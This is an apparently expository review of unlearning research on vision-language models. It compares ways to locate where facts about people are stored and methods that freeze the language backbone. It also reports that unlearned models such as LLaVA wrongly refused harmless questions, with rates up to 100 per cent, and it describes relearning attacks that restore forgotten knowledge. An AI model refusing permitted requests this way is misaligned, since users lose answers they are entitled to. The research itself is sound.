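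Layers 7 to 12 also look inconsistent with layers 1 to 4 in the earlier study, but the two experiments changed different things. LLaVA normally places the image before the question, and each position in its backbone can draw only on positions before it. Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" therefore leaves every activation at the image positions unchanged, and copying those activations from one run to the other has no effect. This means the method of Basu and colleagues could not detect anything at the positions where Ko and colleagues found the face. Basu and colleagues' layers 1 to 4 match the early layers for names much better, which makes sense because the phrase they swapped, like a name, was part of the question. The two studies also tested different knowledge, since Basu and colleagues asked about landmarks, films and other subjects that the models had learned from web-scale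 data.

The tracing results don't separate the effect of the face from that of the clothes, background and lighting, because another person's portrait differs in all of these. MLLMU-Bench has only one portrait per person, so a model could learn to connect an address with a particular picture without learning the face. Testing with a second portrait of the same person in different surroundings would help to check this, because a model that recognises the face should still give the right address.

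The band's boundaries are also approximate. Ko and colleagues chose layers for PAVA, the unlearning method they built on these tests, by ranking the MLP layers by their effect on picture questions and excluding layers 0 and 1. The top eight were layers 7 to 10, 13 to 15 and 18, so layers 11 and 12 were not among them, even though they are inside the reported band. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the nine selected layers were scattered between 8 and 22.

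### Why the traced layer may not be the one to edit

A layer can carry information that it doesn't store. If the weights in layer 5 supply a fact about a person and layer 9 passes it on, restoring layer 9's activations will bring back the answer, even though layer 9's weights contain nothing about that person.

Even when a method correctly locates a fact, that may not help anyone change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence, restored activations from the clean run, and measured the fraction of the lost probability that came back:

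tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noised)) / (p(original) − p(noised))

A value of 0 means the restoration did nothing, and 1 means it fully recovered the answer. Then they used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP weight matrix, to make the model give a false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit to a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there.

The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was about as poor a predictor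 for three other editing methods.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, their closest experiment to unlearning. Tracing was hardly any more useful there. Across all their methods and goals, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in results after they accounted for the choice of layer.

They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact but only some of them do, so an edit to other layers can override what the original ones supply. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact was stored. Basu and colleagues' success in correcting LLaVA's early layers would then not confirm their tracing result, although early layers did work better than middle or late ones.

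The study covers short English sentences in two text-only models, so it can't show that tracing fails for faces. It also compares individual facts, while Ko and colleagues average over people to choose one set of layers for everyone. Averaging could identify a layer that works well in general even if tracing doesn't show which layer is best for each fact. The large effect of layer choice in GPT-J is consistent with this possibility.

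### Moving the weights into a model that never met the person

Ko and colleagues answer the problem of storage with a transplant test. They take the model from before it learned about the invented people, with weights θ_pre, and the starting model, which knows them, with weights θ₀. They copy one type of block from the starting model into the earlier model, from layer 0 up to layer N, and leave everything else as it was. The gain is

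Δ(m, N) = average over F of [S(transplanted model) − S(θ_pre)]

where m is the type of block and F is the forget set. Weights that only pass information along should add little, because the earlier model has nothing about these people for them to pass on.

The reason for replacing weights instead of activations comes from *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025). Replacing an activation also removes all the information that earlier layers had put into it, so it is hard to tell whether a layer retrieved a fact or merely received it. Replacing a layer's weights keeps the incoming information and changes only what the layer does with it.

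In LLaVA, transplanting the MLP weights alone restored 79 per cent of the gain from transplanting both MLP and attention weights, and transplanting the attention weights alone restored 58 per cent. These figures total more than 100 per cent because the contributions overlap. Attention adds 21 points to what the MLPs achieve alone, the MLPs add 42 to what attention achieves alone, and either could supply the remaining 37. Ko and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model stores identity chiefly in the MLPs, but attention's share is large enough that a method that changes only MLPs may leave some of the knowledge in place.

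Capacity could also explain part of the difference. The MLP blocks in this backbone have about twice as many weights as the attention blocks, and even with LoRA they have more trainable weights if every matrix gets an adapter of the same rank.

To find the depth, Ko and colleagues looked at how much each further layer added:

Δ(MLP, N) − Δ(MLP, N − 1)

The gain rose through layers 4 to 7, peaked in layers 8 to 15 and then declined. The peak overlaps with the band from tracing, and the two methods differ enough for the agreement to be meaningful. The test gave a similar result in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

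The order of the transplants matters, however. Because they add layers from the bottom, they measure only what a later layer restores beyond the earlier ones. Nief and colleagues taught four text-only models about invented films, then used the fine-tuned weights only at selected positions. Sometimes it was enough to use them where the model read an actor's name. At other times it was enough to use them at the last position before the answer, where MLP blocks in the final layers retrieved the fact. If LLaVA also has two such routes, adding layers from the bottom would make the late one look unimportant. Repeating the transplants from layer 31 downwards would reveal it.

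The transplant may also measure wording as well as facts. Fine-tuning on a benchmark teaches a model both the name of the city and the phrasing of the answer, such as "The person currently resides in". If the score covers the whole sentence, weights that supply only the phrasing will raise it for every person. Nief and colleagues controlled for this by training one model on the same kinds of sentences without the facts under test. In Gemma and Llama, they found that much of what attention had learned was how to do the task, while retrieving the particular fact depended on the late MLP blocks and the matrix that writes out attention's result. Ko and colleagues don't describe such a control, so some of attention's 58 per cent and the MLPs' 79 per cent may come from wording. Their tracing results don't have this problem, because the clean and corrupted runs use the same model and the same question.

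A successful transplant shows that certain weights are enough to restore much of an answer, but not that changing them is the best way to remove it, which was the concern of Hase and colleagues. A more direct test is to train different layers and compare the results. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Ko and colleagues applied NPO to equally large sets of MLP layers that ranked high, in the middle or low in tracing. Before this training, the model gave correct facts in 84 per cent of its answers about the people to be forgotten and 83 per cent of those about retained people. Training the highest-ranked layers reduced these figures to 50 and 77 per cent. Training the middle layers reduced them to 66 and 72 per cent, which means less forgetting and more damage to knowledge of the retained people. Training the lowest-ranked layers reduced them to 16 and 17 per cent.

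Tracing did help to choose among MLP layers here, at least in one model, with one run per setting. Tracing alone would have been a poor guide. Attention also had a strong tracing peak, but training the attention layers around that peak left 74 per cent of the answers about the forgotten people correct.

### Which weights do identity and ordinary vision share?

Knowing where facts are stored doesn't tell a developer what else depends on the same weights. For this, Ko and colleagues used Fisher information. They asked two kinds of question about each portrait. "Where does this person live?" requires stored knowledge about the person, while "What color is this person's hair?" requires only the picture. For each kind of question c and each weight θⱼ they calculated

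Fⱼ(c) = average over questions of (∂S/∂θⱼ)²

and then compared the two sets of values within a module M:

ρ(M) = cosine of F(identity) and F(visual attributes)

Squared gradients can't be negative, so ρ lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the two kinds of question depend on entirely different weights, and 1 if they depend on the same weights in the same proportions.

The overlap was highest in the vision encoder and the projector, lower in the backbone's attention blocks, and lowest in its MLPs. The order was the same in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ko and colleagues infer that changes to the MLPs should interfere least with vision. But their comparison groups all the MLPs together, so it gives no reason to prefer layers 7–12 over later ones.

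High overlap in the encoder doesn't show that the encoder stores identities. The model needs the picture to answer both questions, and the picture passes through the encoder and the projector, so the answers would depend on many of the same visual weights even if neither component held anything about this person. In the MLPs, by contrast, answering a question about an address can require facts that aren't needed for one about hair colour.

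The cosine also ignores the size of the Fisher values, which would matter for unlearning. Suppose a module has only two weights, with Fisher values of 4 and 1 for identity questions. Values of 400 and 100 for visual questions would give an overlap of 1, and so would values of 0.04 and 0.01, but changing the weights would affect vision far more in the first case. Squaring also removes the sign of each gradient, so ρ can't show whether an update that weakens the model's recall of an address would help or hurt its answer about hair. The gradients describe only very small changes to the starting model, so they may poorly predict the effects of a long unlearning run.

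Results from actual unlearning only partly agree with the ranking. As the encoder's high overlap would suggest, accuracy on celebrity pictures fell when Huo and colleagues unlearned in the encoder alone. But in PULSE, Kawakami and colleagues found that general visual ability suffered much less when they changed the high-overlap projector along with the backbone than when they changed the backbone alone. Although they could change far more of the backbone than a band of MLP layers, a developer still can't predict an update's side effects directly from the overlap.

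### Facts can only be where training could put them

All of these measurements depend on which weights the researcher fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can put knowledge about invented people only into the weights it is allowed to change, so no test will find that knowledge in an encoder that stayed frozen. That result would follow from how the researcher prepared the model, even though it would look like a discovery about vision-language models.

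| Study | How the model learned the facts | Parts that could change at the time | Parts examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Original training on web-scale data | Encoder when OpenAI trained CLIP; backbone in text pretraining; projector and backbone in LLaVA's training | Backbone |
| Ko and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning on benchmark profiles | Not stated | Backbone in tracing and transplant; all parts in Fisher overlap |
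| Huo and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning on benchmark profiles | Encoder, projector and backbone | All parts, through unlearning |

Huo and colleagues let the encoder change during fine-tuning, so their starting model is better suited to a search for identities there, though the encoder may not have learned anything important. Unlearning in the encoder alone succeeded, but this doesn't show that identities were stored there, because an encoder that had become worse at distinguishing faces would produce the same forgetting. In LLaVA, the weights their mask selected for forgetting were concentrated in the middle MLP and attention layers, which broadly agrees with Ko and colleagues about depth.

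Ko and colleagues report fine-tuning their starting model with LoRA on all the profiles, but they don't say which parts received the added matrices. For the unlearning methods they compare with PAVA, they placed the matrices in all the attention and MLP layers of the backbone. If they did the same for the starting model, everything it learned about the invented people went into the backbone, so the finding that the backbone stores identity was guaranteed. The division between MLPs and attention, and between early and late layers, would still be informative, because the knowledge could have gone to any of those places.

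If the encoder and projector were trainable too, the transplant leaves a different gap. It moved only MLP and attention weights in the backbone, so the figure of 79 per cent is a share of what those two together restore. The full effect of fine-tuning may be larger. To find out, one would compare the gain from the combined transplant with the whole difference between the two models:

Δ(MLP + attention, all layers) / average over F of [S(θ₀) − S(θ_pre)]

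A ratio near 1 would mean that the backbone's weights were enough to restore almost all of the gain. A ratio of 0.6 would mean that a large part of the gain depended on the encoder and projector, or on their interaction with the backbone. One could then also transplant the encoder and projector separately. The experiment would be most useful if repeated with three starting models, one with only the backbone trainable, one with the projector also trainable, and one with all three parts trainable. If the facts stayed mostly in the middle MLP layers even when training could have put them elsewhere, the evidence that those layers store them would be much stronger.

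Whether the encoder stayed frozen while the model learned about these people also affects the Fisher overlap. A frozen encoder has no weights adapted to them, so the model can use only the encoder's general visual abilities to answer identity questions. Heavy overlap with questions about hair and clothing is therefore unsurprising. An encoder that had learned the faces might contain some more specialised weights, and the overlap could be lower.

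### People the model already knew

Pretraining can store knowledge about real people in both the encoder and the backbone. CLIP's encoder could learn to separate the faces of people whose names often appeared in its training captions, and the backbone's pretraining text covered many of the same people. The two-stage account is therefore plausible for celebrities, with the encoder contributing a good deal to the identification and the backbone supplying most of the facts. When an invented person is introduced by fine-tuning only the backbone, the backbone has to learn both the facts and their connection to the face.

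The transplant test is of little use for checking this because it requires a copy of the model from just before it learned about the person, and no such copy exists for someone whose name and face appeared throughout pretraining. Tracing and Fisher overlap can still be used, but neither can show by itself which weights store the knowledge.

Facts learned in pretraining may also be stored in much less consistent layers than facts about invented people. In GPT-J, Hase and colleagues traced many of the 652 facts to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers that editing methods usually target. When Ko and colleagues traced four separate groups of 25 invented people in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three groups had the same top seven layers as the original forget set, and the fourth differed by one layer. But averages over 25 people can hide differences between individuals, and the model learned about all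 these people in the same round of fine-tuning, from similar questions.

The pattern may be less clear when the training material is more natural. Nief and colleagues taught Gemma about recent films from twenty Wikipedia articles, with five rewritten versions of each. The actor's name and the last position before the answer were still the important positions, but neither route worked as well alone as it had with invented films and template sentences. Ko and colleagues likewise warn that their localisation may be sharper than it would be in deployed models, which are trained on many web pages that repeat the same information about a person.

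A developer who has to remove a public figure therefore shouldn't assume that the facts are in layers 7 to 12, or that changing those layers will stop the encoder from distinguishing the face. Ko and colleagues had to select the layers again for each model, even among those fine-tuned on invented people.

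## Is it enough to change the visual side and freeze the language backbone?

The idea of freezing the backbone comes from the two-stage account. If the visual side identifies the person and the backbone then recalls the facts, a developer only has to break the first stage, because a model that can't identify the person in a portrait can't use the portrait to recall their address.

Freezing the backbone also keeps text-only answers unchanged and leaves much less to train, since the encoder and projector hold less than 5 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's parameters.

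The case for freezing the backbone is weakest where it assumes that the visual side does all the identifying. When Ko and colleagues swapped portraits, the effect appeared in layers 7 to 12 of the backbone, so some of the identification may happen there. Training the visual side can still stop recognition, because it changes what those layers receive. But the backbone would respond to the old image vectors as before, so anyone with a copy of the weights could try to restore recognition by putting back an earlier encoder and projector. This is a bigger concern for open models than for models that users can reach only through a website.

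### How Visual Knowledge Distillation works

*MLLM Machine Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps the backbone frozen and aims to remove only visual knowledge. The paper was released in December 2025 and revised in February 2026, and also goes by the title *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*.

Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In Visual Knowledge Distillation (VKD), the teacher is the starting model and the student is the copy that has to forget. The student learns to match the output vectors of the teacher's projector, but only for pictures of people it should still recognise. LLaVA's projector produces 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each picture, about 2.4 million in total, so this training signal is far more detailed than a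 short written answer.

Let F_v and F_t be the picture questions and text-only questions about the people to be forgotten, and let R_v and R_t be the same for the retained people. With E₀ and P₀ for the teacher's encoder and projector, the objective is

minimise −α L(F_v) + L(F_t) + L(R_v) + L(R_t) + β D

D = ‖P(E(v)) − P₀(E₀(v))‖², for pictures v of retained people

The first term is gradient ascent on picture questions about the people to be forgotten, and α sets its strength. A mask like the one in MMUnlearner limits this term to selected weights. The next three terms are ordinary training on everything the model should still answer, and the last is the distillation term. Wang and colleagues chose α = 1.25 and β = 0.3. Raising either one far enough reduced accuracy on pictures of celebrities.

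They also remove, or prune, the neurons most closely tied to the material to be forgotten. Pruning first and then training with the mask gave the best results. Both steps apply only to the encoder's MLP layers, mainly the deeper ones, because earlier research found that deeper layers represent whole objects and abstract concepts, while the first layers represent texture.

Two of the five terms, L(F_t) and L(R_t), should have no effect. A text-only question doesn't involve E or P, so these terms have no gradient with respect to the weights being trained. They can have an effect only if the text questions come with an image, such as a blank placeholder, but Wang and colleagues describe leaving the image out.

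Their reason for adding the distillation term is also questionable. They argue that the training signal from the written answer becomes much weaker as it passes back through a frozen backbone. But freezing weights doesn't weaken the gradient that passes through them. At the first step, the encoder receives the same gradient whether or not the backbone is trainable. The ablations, which remove parts of the method to see what each contributes, suggest a different reason that distillation helps.

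### What the distillation term contributes

On MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA-1.5-7B, VKD lowered accuracy on picture questions about the forgotten people from 45.8 to 29.8 per cent, and MMUnlearner lowered it to 31.2. If the forget set has 125 questions, as MMUnlearner's scores suggest, the two methods differ by about two questions. On the CLEAR benchmark, accuracy fell from 63.3 per cent to 32.7 with VKD and 36.2 with MMUnlearner. VKD's scores were also lower, by 1.2 and 1.3 points, when Wang and colleagues repeated the two tests with Qwen2-VL-7B.

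Accuracy on other visual tasks fell slightly. On CLEAR with LLaVA, it fell from 53.7 to 52.3 per cent on everyday visual questions and from 85.4 to 84.8 on real faces. Accuracy on retained people fell more, from 54.0 to 49.6, though MMUnlearner lowered it more, to 46.6.

The ablations on MLLMU-Bench show how much of this depends on the added terms. All figures are percentages of questions that LLaVA answered correctly.

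| Setting | Forget set, picture / text | Retain set, picture / text | Celebrities, picture / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.8 / 38.4 | 45.2 / 37.5 | 47.4 / 54.9 |
| Whole model, gradient difference | 40.0 / 33.6 | 44.3 / 31.5 | 46.6 / 53.6 |
| Whole model, mask and distillation | 35.6 / 31.8 | 42.1 / 34.1 | 45.9 / 52.6 |
| Visual side only | 15.8 / 24.0 | 20.5 / 35.0 | 19.8 / 45.6 |
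| Visual side, mask | 33.2 / 33.4 | 39.1 / 36.1 | 40.5 / 52.9 |
| Visual side, distillation | 30.8 / 30.6 | 40.7 / 34.9 | 44.8 / 53.5 |
| Visual side, mask and distillation | 29.8 / 35.8 | 45.0 / 36.1 | 46.9 / 54.9 |

Training only the visual side, without a mask or distillation, cut accuracy on pictures of retained people and celebrities by more than half, to below the 25 per cent that guessing would give if each question has four options. The signal from the written answers was strong enough to change the visual side, but it changed the image vectors for everyone. The distillation term prevents this by tying the vectors for retained people to their old values. With distillation but no mask, accuracy on celebrity pictures was 44.8 per cent instead of 19.8.

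Wang and colleagues add that distillation also helps the model forget. This is true when the mask is already in place: adding distillation then lowers accuracy on the forgotten people from 33.2 to 29.8 per cent. Without the mask, adding distillation raises it from 15.8 to 30.8 per cent. The 15.8 isn't a better result, because that model had lost much of its ability to answer questions about any portrait.

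The text scores should all equal those of the starting model, but, as in the encoder-only run by Huo and colleagues, they don't. Accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people fell to 24.0 per cent in the plain visual-side run and to 35.8 per cent with the full method. A placeholder image in the text questions would explain the changes, and would also allow the two text terms in the objective to have an effect. Whatever the cause, these experiments don't show that freezing the backbone protects text answers.

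### Did MMUnlearner show that visual-side training is worse?

Wang and colleagues present distillation as the solution to a known weakness. They cite MMUnlearner, by Huo and colleagues, as evidence that training only the encoder and projector works less well than training the whole model. But the table in the February 2025 version of MMUnlearner has no row for training only those two parts, and the abstract of the version published in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2025 has no claim about which part to train.

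In VKD's ablations, plain visual-side training did far more damage than gradient difference applied to the whole model. It also caused more forgetting, so the two runs don't show which choice does more damage for the same amount of forgetting.

With the mask and distillation added, the visual-side run beat the whole-model run on all six measures. But the whole-model run was a weak baseline. It did worse on all six than MMUnlearner, which also trains the whole model with a mask but without distillation. VKD's advantage over MMUnlearner on this benchmark is at most 1.6 points on any measure. These results show that freezing the backbone can work about as well as training everything, but not that it works better.

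### Training cost and recovery of forgotten knowledge

Freezing the backbone saved more time than memory. VKD took 16.7 minutes per epoch, or 15.4 without the distillation term, compared with 23.6 for MMUnlearner and 43.3 for gradient ascent on the whole model. It used 47.7 gigabytes of memory, only 2.8 less than MMUnlearner, partly because the forgetting loss still depends on the written answer. The computer therefore has to hold the backbone in memory and run every example through it, forwards and backwards, even though the backbone's weights never change.

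Wang and colleagues suggest that the speed would suit a service that receives deletion requests one after another, but repeated updates could still damage the model. When Kawakami and colleagues removed 50 people in five batches, the updates nearly wiped out general visual ability, though their method used gradient ascent without distillation. A visual-side method would need the same kind of test, measuring accuracy on retained people and unrelated images after every request.

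They did test whether forgotten visual knowledge comes back easily, using a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little of the forgotten data to see how much of the rest returns. After five epochs on 20 per cent of that data, accuracy on picture questions about the forgotten people rose from 29.3 to 30.6 per cent with VKD and from 29.1 to 37.4 per cent with MMUnlearner. Their definition of the measure makes a larger gap better, but the gaps they report are these increases, so a smaller gap means less recovery.

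MMUnlearner did much better in a later test with different data. Lin and colleagues retrained several unlearned copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pictures of real celebrities. When they asked for names in the original wording, MMUnlearner's forgetting was the hardest to reverse, and it weakened significantly only after they had retrained on half of the forget set. The encoder-only methods they tested were easier to reverse, though these didn't include VKD. Freezing the backbone therefore doesn't reliably make forgetting more durable.

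### Two other ways to train the encoder

Lin and colleagues list AUVIC and HFRU as methods that train only the vision encoder. Both remove real public figures whom the models already recognised from pretraining, so they extend the evidence beyond invented people. AIM and null-space forgetting also train the visual side, but they rely on constraining the update.

In *AUVIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning among people who look alike. When they used gradient ascent to make LLaVA forget Donald Trump, its recognition of him fell from 93 to 3 per cent, but its recognition of Joe Biden also fell, to 11 per cent, and its recognition of Boris Johnson fell to 23 per cent. Recognition of Taylor Swift was largely unaffected.

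AUVIC adds LoRA matrices of rank 32 to LLaVA's encoder and freezes everything else, including the projector. It trains the encoder against a second small network, the generator, which adds faint noise to each photograph and can change any pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3 per cent of its range. The two networks have opposite goals:

min over encoder, max over generator of L_f + λ L_p + β L_c

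L_f is high when the model gives a high score to any token of the target's name. The generator searches for noise that raises these scores, and the encoder learns to keep them low despite the noise. L_p is high when the model fails to recognise similar people. L_c is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the noisy and clean pictures, and it keeps the rest of the model's output stable.

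Chen and colleagues choose which people to protect by taking a GPT-written list of public figures and comparing the word vectors of their names with those of the target's name. This doesn't quite fit the problem, because the people at risk are those who look like the target, and their names may have little in common with the target's.

After unlearning Trump with AUVIC, the model left him out of its answers for 93.6 per cent of group photographs and still recognised other people in 83.2 per cent. Averaged over all targets, the figures were 97.0 and 75.3 per cent. The original LLaVA had recognised the people in all of these pictures, because Chen and colleagues had discarded those it got wrong. The model therefore lost about a quarter of its ability to recognise other people, compared with about 70 per cent under gradient ascent. The methods scored almost the same on the test of general visual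 ability, a set of science questions. For Trump, AUVIC scored 63.05 and gradient ascent 63.07.

Freezing the backbone has another side effect. If the encoder stops identifying a face correctly, the backbone still produces an answer, which may be another person's name. HFRU (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*) trains the encoder in two stages to avoid this.

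In the first stage, the original model describes each picture in the forget set. The target word in each description is then replaced with one from the retain set, such as "rabbit" for "dog", and the encoder is trained to make the model give the altered description. This breaks the old association but teaches false ones. On faces, 86.7 per cent of the answers after this stage had nothing to do with the picture.

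The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards answers instead of supplying a correct one. The model writes five answers to each question. An answer about a forgotten subject loses points for every mention of the target or a synonym and gains points for a broader term, such as "animal" for "dog". An answer about a retained subject scores 1 if it contains the right word and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

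A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation + ε)

where r is the answer's own reward and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A penalty for moving too far from a reference model limits the overall change.

Jia and colleagues prove that, for an ideally trained model, the reward for broader terms lowers the rate of made-up objects, because making broader answers more likely leaves less probability for all other answers. The proof doesn't guarantee that training the encoder alone can reach this ideal.

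In the test on faces, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was trained to forget some of ten celebrities. Afterwards, it failed to name the forgotten ones in 99.7 per cent of cases and named the retained ones correctly in 99.7 per cent. Irrelevant answers fell to 1.3 per cent. The model's average score on four general visual benchmarks was 59.9 before unlearning and 60.5 after, so training the encoder doesn't have to reduce general visual ability.

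That retention score is higher than the starting model's 80.6 per cent because the training rewarded correct names for the retained celebrities. It is weak evidence of whether the model can still name the many people outside the ten, for whom the training did not reward correct names.

| | Wang and colleagues, VKD | Chen and colleagues, AUVIC | Jia and colleagues, HFRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts trained | Encoder and projector | Encoder, through LoRA | Encoder |
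| How it forgets | Masked gradient ascent and pruning | Suppresses the target's name in pictures with added noise | False descriptions, then a penalty for naming the target |
| How it protects other knowledge | Matches the teacher's image vectors | Preserves recognition of people with similar names | Rewards correct answers about retained subjects |
| Subjects | Invented people | Public figures | Celebrities and objects |
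| Tests of textual knowledge about the subject | Yes | None | None |

The strongest evidence for freezing the backbone comes from yes-or-no questions such as "Is the person in the image Alex Ferguson?" A model can learn to avoid writing a name and still answer yes when the question supplies it. After unlearning with HFRU, the model failed these questions, as intended, for 96.3 per cent of the forgotten pictures. When Jia and colleagues trained all the parameters with the same method, forgetting dropped sharply on these questions. They think the backbone had learned not to produce the name while the visual recognition remained.

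Lin and the same four colleagues later found a similar gap, with HFRU at 96.0 per cent and MMUnlearner at 59.0. RAZOR, another method that trains only the encoder, scored 7.0. Freezing the backbone stops it from learning to withhold the name, but the loss function still has to remove the recognition.

### The facts are still there in text

None of these methods removes what the backbone can say about a person. After a successful run, a model may fail to recognise the woman in the portrait, but someone who types her name can still get her address. A user who has only a photograph could find the name with another tool and then ask the model. Including the name in a question about the photograph may also work, because the backbone can then use the name instead of the face.

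This is the intended result for visual-only removal, but for full removal it is a failure that more training of the visual side can't fix.

Wang and colleagues propose that developers who want to remove both kinds of knowledge run an ordinary text unlearning method on the backbone after the visual step. They do not report testing this sequence. In the notation used earlier, the visual step changes the answer to a picture question from B(P(E(v)), q) to B(P′(E′(v)), q), and the text step then changes it to B′(P′(E′(v)), q). The text step also changes text-only answers from B(q) to B′(q).

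The second step could disturb the first. VKD trains the encoder and projector to make the old backbone fail on certain faces, and distillation keeps the image vectors for other people in a form that the old backbone can use. Neither result is guaranteed to hold with a new backbone. The model might recognize some of the forgotten faces again, or its answers about retained people might get worse even though their image vectors haven't changed. Reversing the order of the steps would avoid this problem, because VKD would then train the visual side against the final backbone.

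The proposal also gives up much of the benefit of freezing. Text answers about other people would no longer be guaranteed to stay intact, and the developer would have to train the backbone as well. General visual ability could also suffer, as it did when Kawakami and colleagues trained the backbone alone. To find out whether the two steps are worthwhile, researchers would need to compare both orders with a single run that trains all the parts on picture and text questions together, matching the level of forgetting on each type of question.

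## Why does unlearning disturb the projector, and can that be prevented?

The projector has only 0.3 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's parameters, but everything the backbone learns about a picture passes through it. If x is one of the encoder's 576 vectors, the projector computes

P(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The same weights process every vector of every picture. If unlearning changes b₂, for example, all 576 vectors shift by the same amount, whether the picture shows the person to be forgotten or a bar chart. This fits the finding by Ko and colleagues that questions about identity and questions about hair colour depend on many of the same projector weights.

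Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025) argue in *SineProject* that the projector is the weak point in unlearning. In their account, unlearning makes the projector ill-conditioned, meaning it responds far more strongly to some changes than to others. Image and text vectors then drift apart ("alignment drift"), and the model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it refuses both.

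### Refusing harmless questions

The refusals come from *SafeEraser*, an earlier benchmark for removing harmful knowledge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025; not the group behind AUVIC) built it from 3,000 pictures and 28,800 question-answer pairs. To measure wrongful refusals, they pair questions from the forget set with harmless pictures and count how often the model refuses, which they call the safe answer refusal rate (SARR).

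One of Chen and colleagues' unlearning methods, preference optimisation, trains the model to give fixed refusals to harmful questions while preserving its answers on the retain set. After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused every harmful question, but it also refused all the same questions when they were asked about a harmless picture. They then added training examples that paired the forget-set questions with harmless pictures and the original model's answers. This method, which they call prompt decoupling, lowered wrongful refusals to 30.3 per cent.

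The wrongful refusal rate may include garbled or empty answers as well as refusals. After gradient difference, the model refused none of the harmful questions, yet its wrongful refusal rate was 100 per cent. It would be strange for a model to refuse questions only when the picture is harmless. The results for preference optimisation are easier to interpret because that method teaches the model to refuse.

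### What ill-conditioned means

A Jacobian is a table of partial derivatives that shows how a small change in each input affects each output. Garg and colleagues treat the projector's weights as the inputs and its output vector as the output, so their Jacobian describes how the image vectors change when training adjusts the weights.

Suppose there are only two weights and two outputs, and consider two possible Jacobians, with a semicolon between the rows:

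A = [2, 1; 1, 2]

B = [1, 0.99; 0.99, 1]

With A, increasing both weights by 1 changes the outputs by (3, 3), three times the size of the change in the weights. Increasing one weight by 1 and decreasing the other by 1 changes the outputs by (1, −1), the same size as the weight change. These factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values of A. The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so κ(A) = 3.

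With B, the same two changes give (1.99, 1.99) and (0.01, −0.01), so κ(B) = 1.99/0.01 = 199. Moving the weights in opposite directions has almost no effect. Training will be slow when it needs this second kind of change, and a learning rate large enough to speed it up may make the first kind unstable. For plain gradient descent on a squared error, the two rates of progress differ by a factor of κ², which is 9 for A and about 39,600 for B.

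Garg and colleagues report condition numbers above a million for the projector's second layer after ordinary unlearning. According to the supplement to *SineProject*, these figures are the condition numbers of the weight matrices W₁ and W₂, not of the Jacobian. The two can differ greatly. For a single image vector, the part of the Jacobian that belongs to W₂ has equal singular values, so its condition number is 1 whatever W₂ contains. The condition number of W₂ still shows how unevenly the second layer passes on differences between image vectors, but it doesn't directly measure the Jacobian's condition number, which is what the theory is about.

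It is also unclear how much of the problem unlearning creates. In the supplement's record of one run, κ(W₂) was already 1.22 million after the first epoch and rose 3.3-fold to 4.01 million after the seventh, whereas the main paper describes a deterioration of three to four orders of magnitude. LLaVA's projector may have had a condition number near a million before unlearning began, when the model worked normally. Anyone could check this by computing the condition number for the released model.

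### Measuring alignment drift

Garg and colleagues showed the drift by comparing the projected vectors of 100 pictures with the text vectors of their captions. Before much unlearning, each picture was most similar to its own caption. After seven epochs of ordinary unlearning, this pattern had weakened, but with their method it stayed clear.

Their other evidence is the Modality Integration Rate, which Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, designed for judging a model's first stage of training. It measures the distance between the image vectors and the text vectors in every layer k of the backbone:

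MIR = log Σₖ [ ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½) ]

Here μᵥ and Σᵥ are the mean and covariance of the image vectors in layer k, and μₜ and Σₜ are those of the text vectors. Before computing the distance, Huang and colleagues scale the vectors so that the average text vector has length 1, and remove outliers. A lower value means the two groups are closer together. After unlearning on SafeEraser with preference optimisation and prompt decoupling, MIR was 4.68 with an ordinary projector and 2.34 with the modified one.

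This measure can't show whether the model connects a picture with the right words. When Huang and colleagues replaced matching captions with unrelated news text, the value hardly changed. The value depends on the backbone's layers as well as the projector, so training the backbone could change it too. Garg and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues for an optimal range of 2.5 to 3.0. Garg and colleagues' own value of 2.34 is below that range, although their main text gives about 2.7 for the same method.

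### Adding a sine to the weights

The remedy freezes the original weight matrices and adds a new trainable matrix to each, after taking the sine of every entry:

P(x) = (W₂ + sin ΔW₂) φ((W₁ + sin ΔW₁)x + b₁) + b₂

Training changes ΔW₁, ΔW₂ and the two bias vectors. Since a sine lies between −1 and 1, no weight can move more than 1 from its original value, however large the entries of ΔW become.

Garg and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simpler projector, in which sin W₁ and sin W₂ replace the weight matrices entirely. They prove that its Jacobian stays bounded as W₁ and W₂ grow, except for a possible dependence on b₁, whereas parts of an ordinary projector's Jacobian can grow without limit. They conclude that the sine version is better conditioned.

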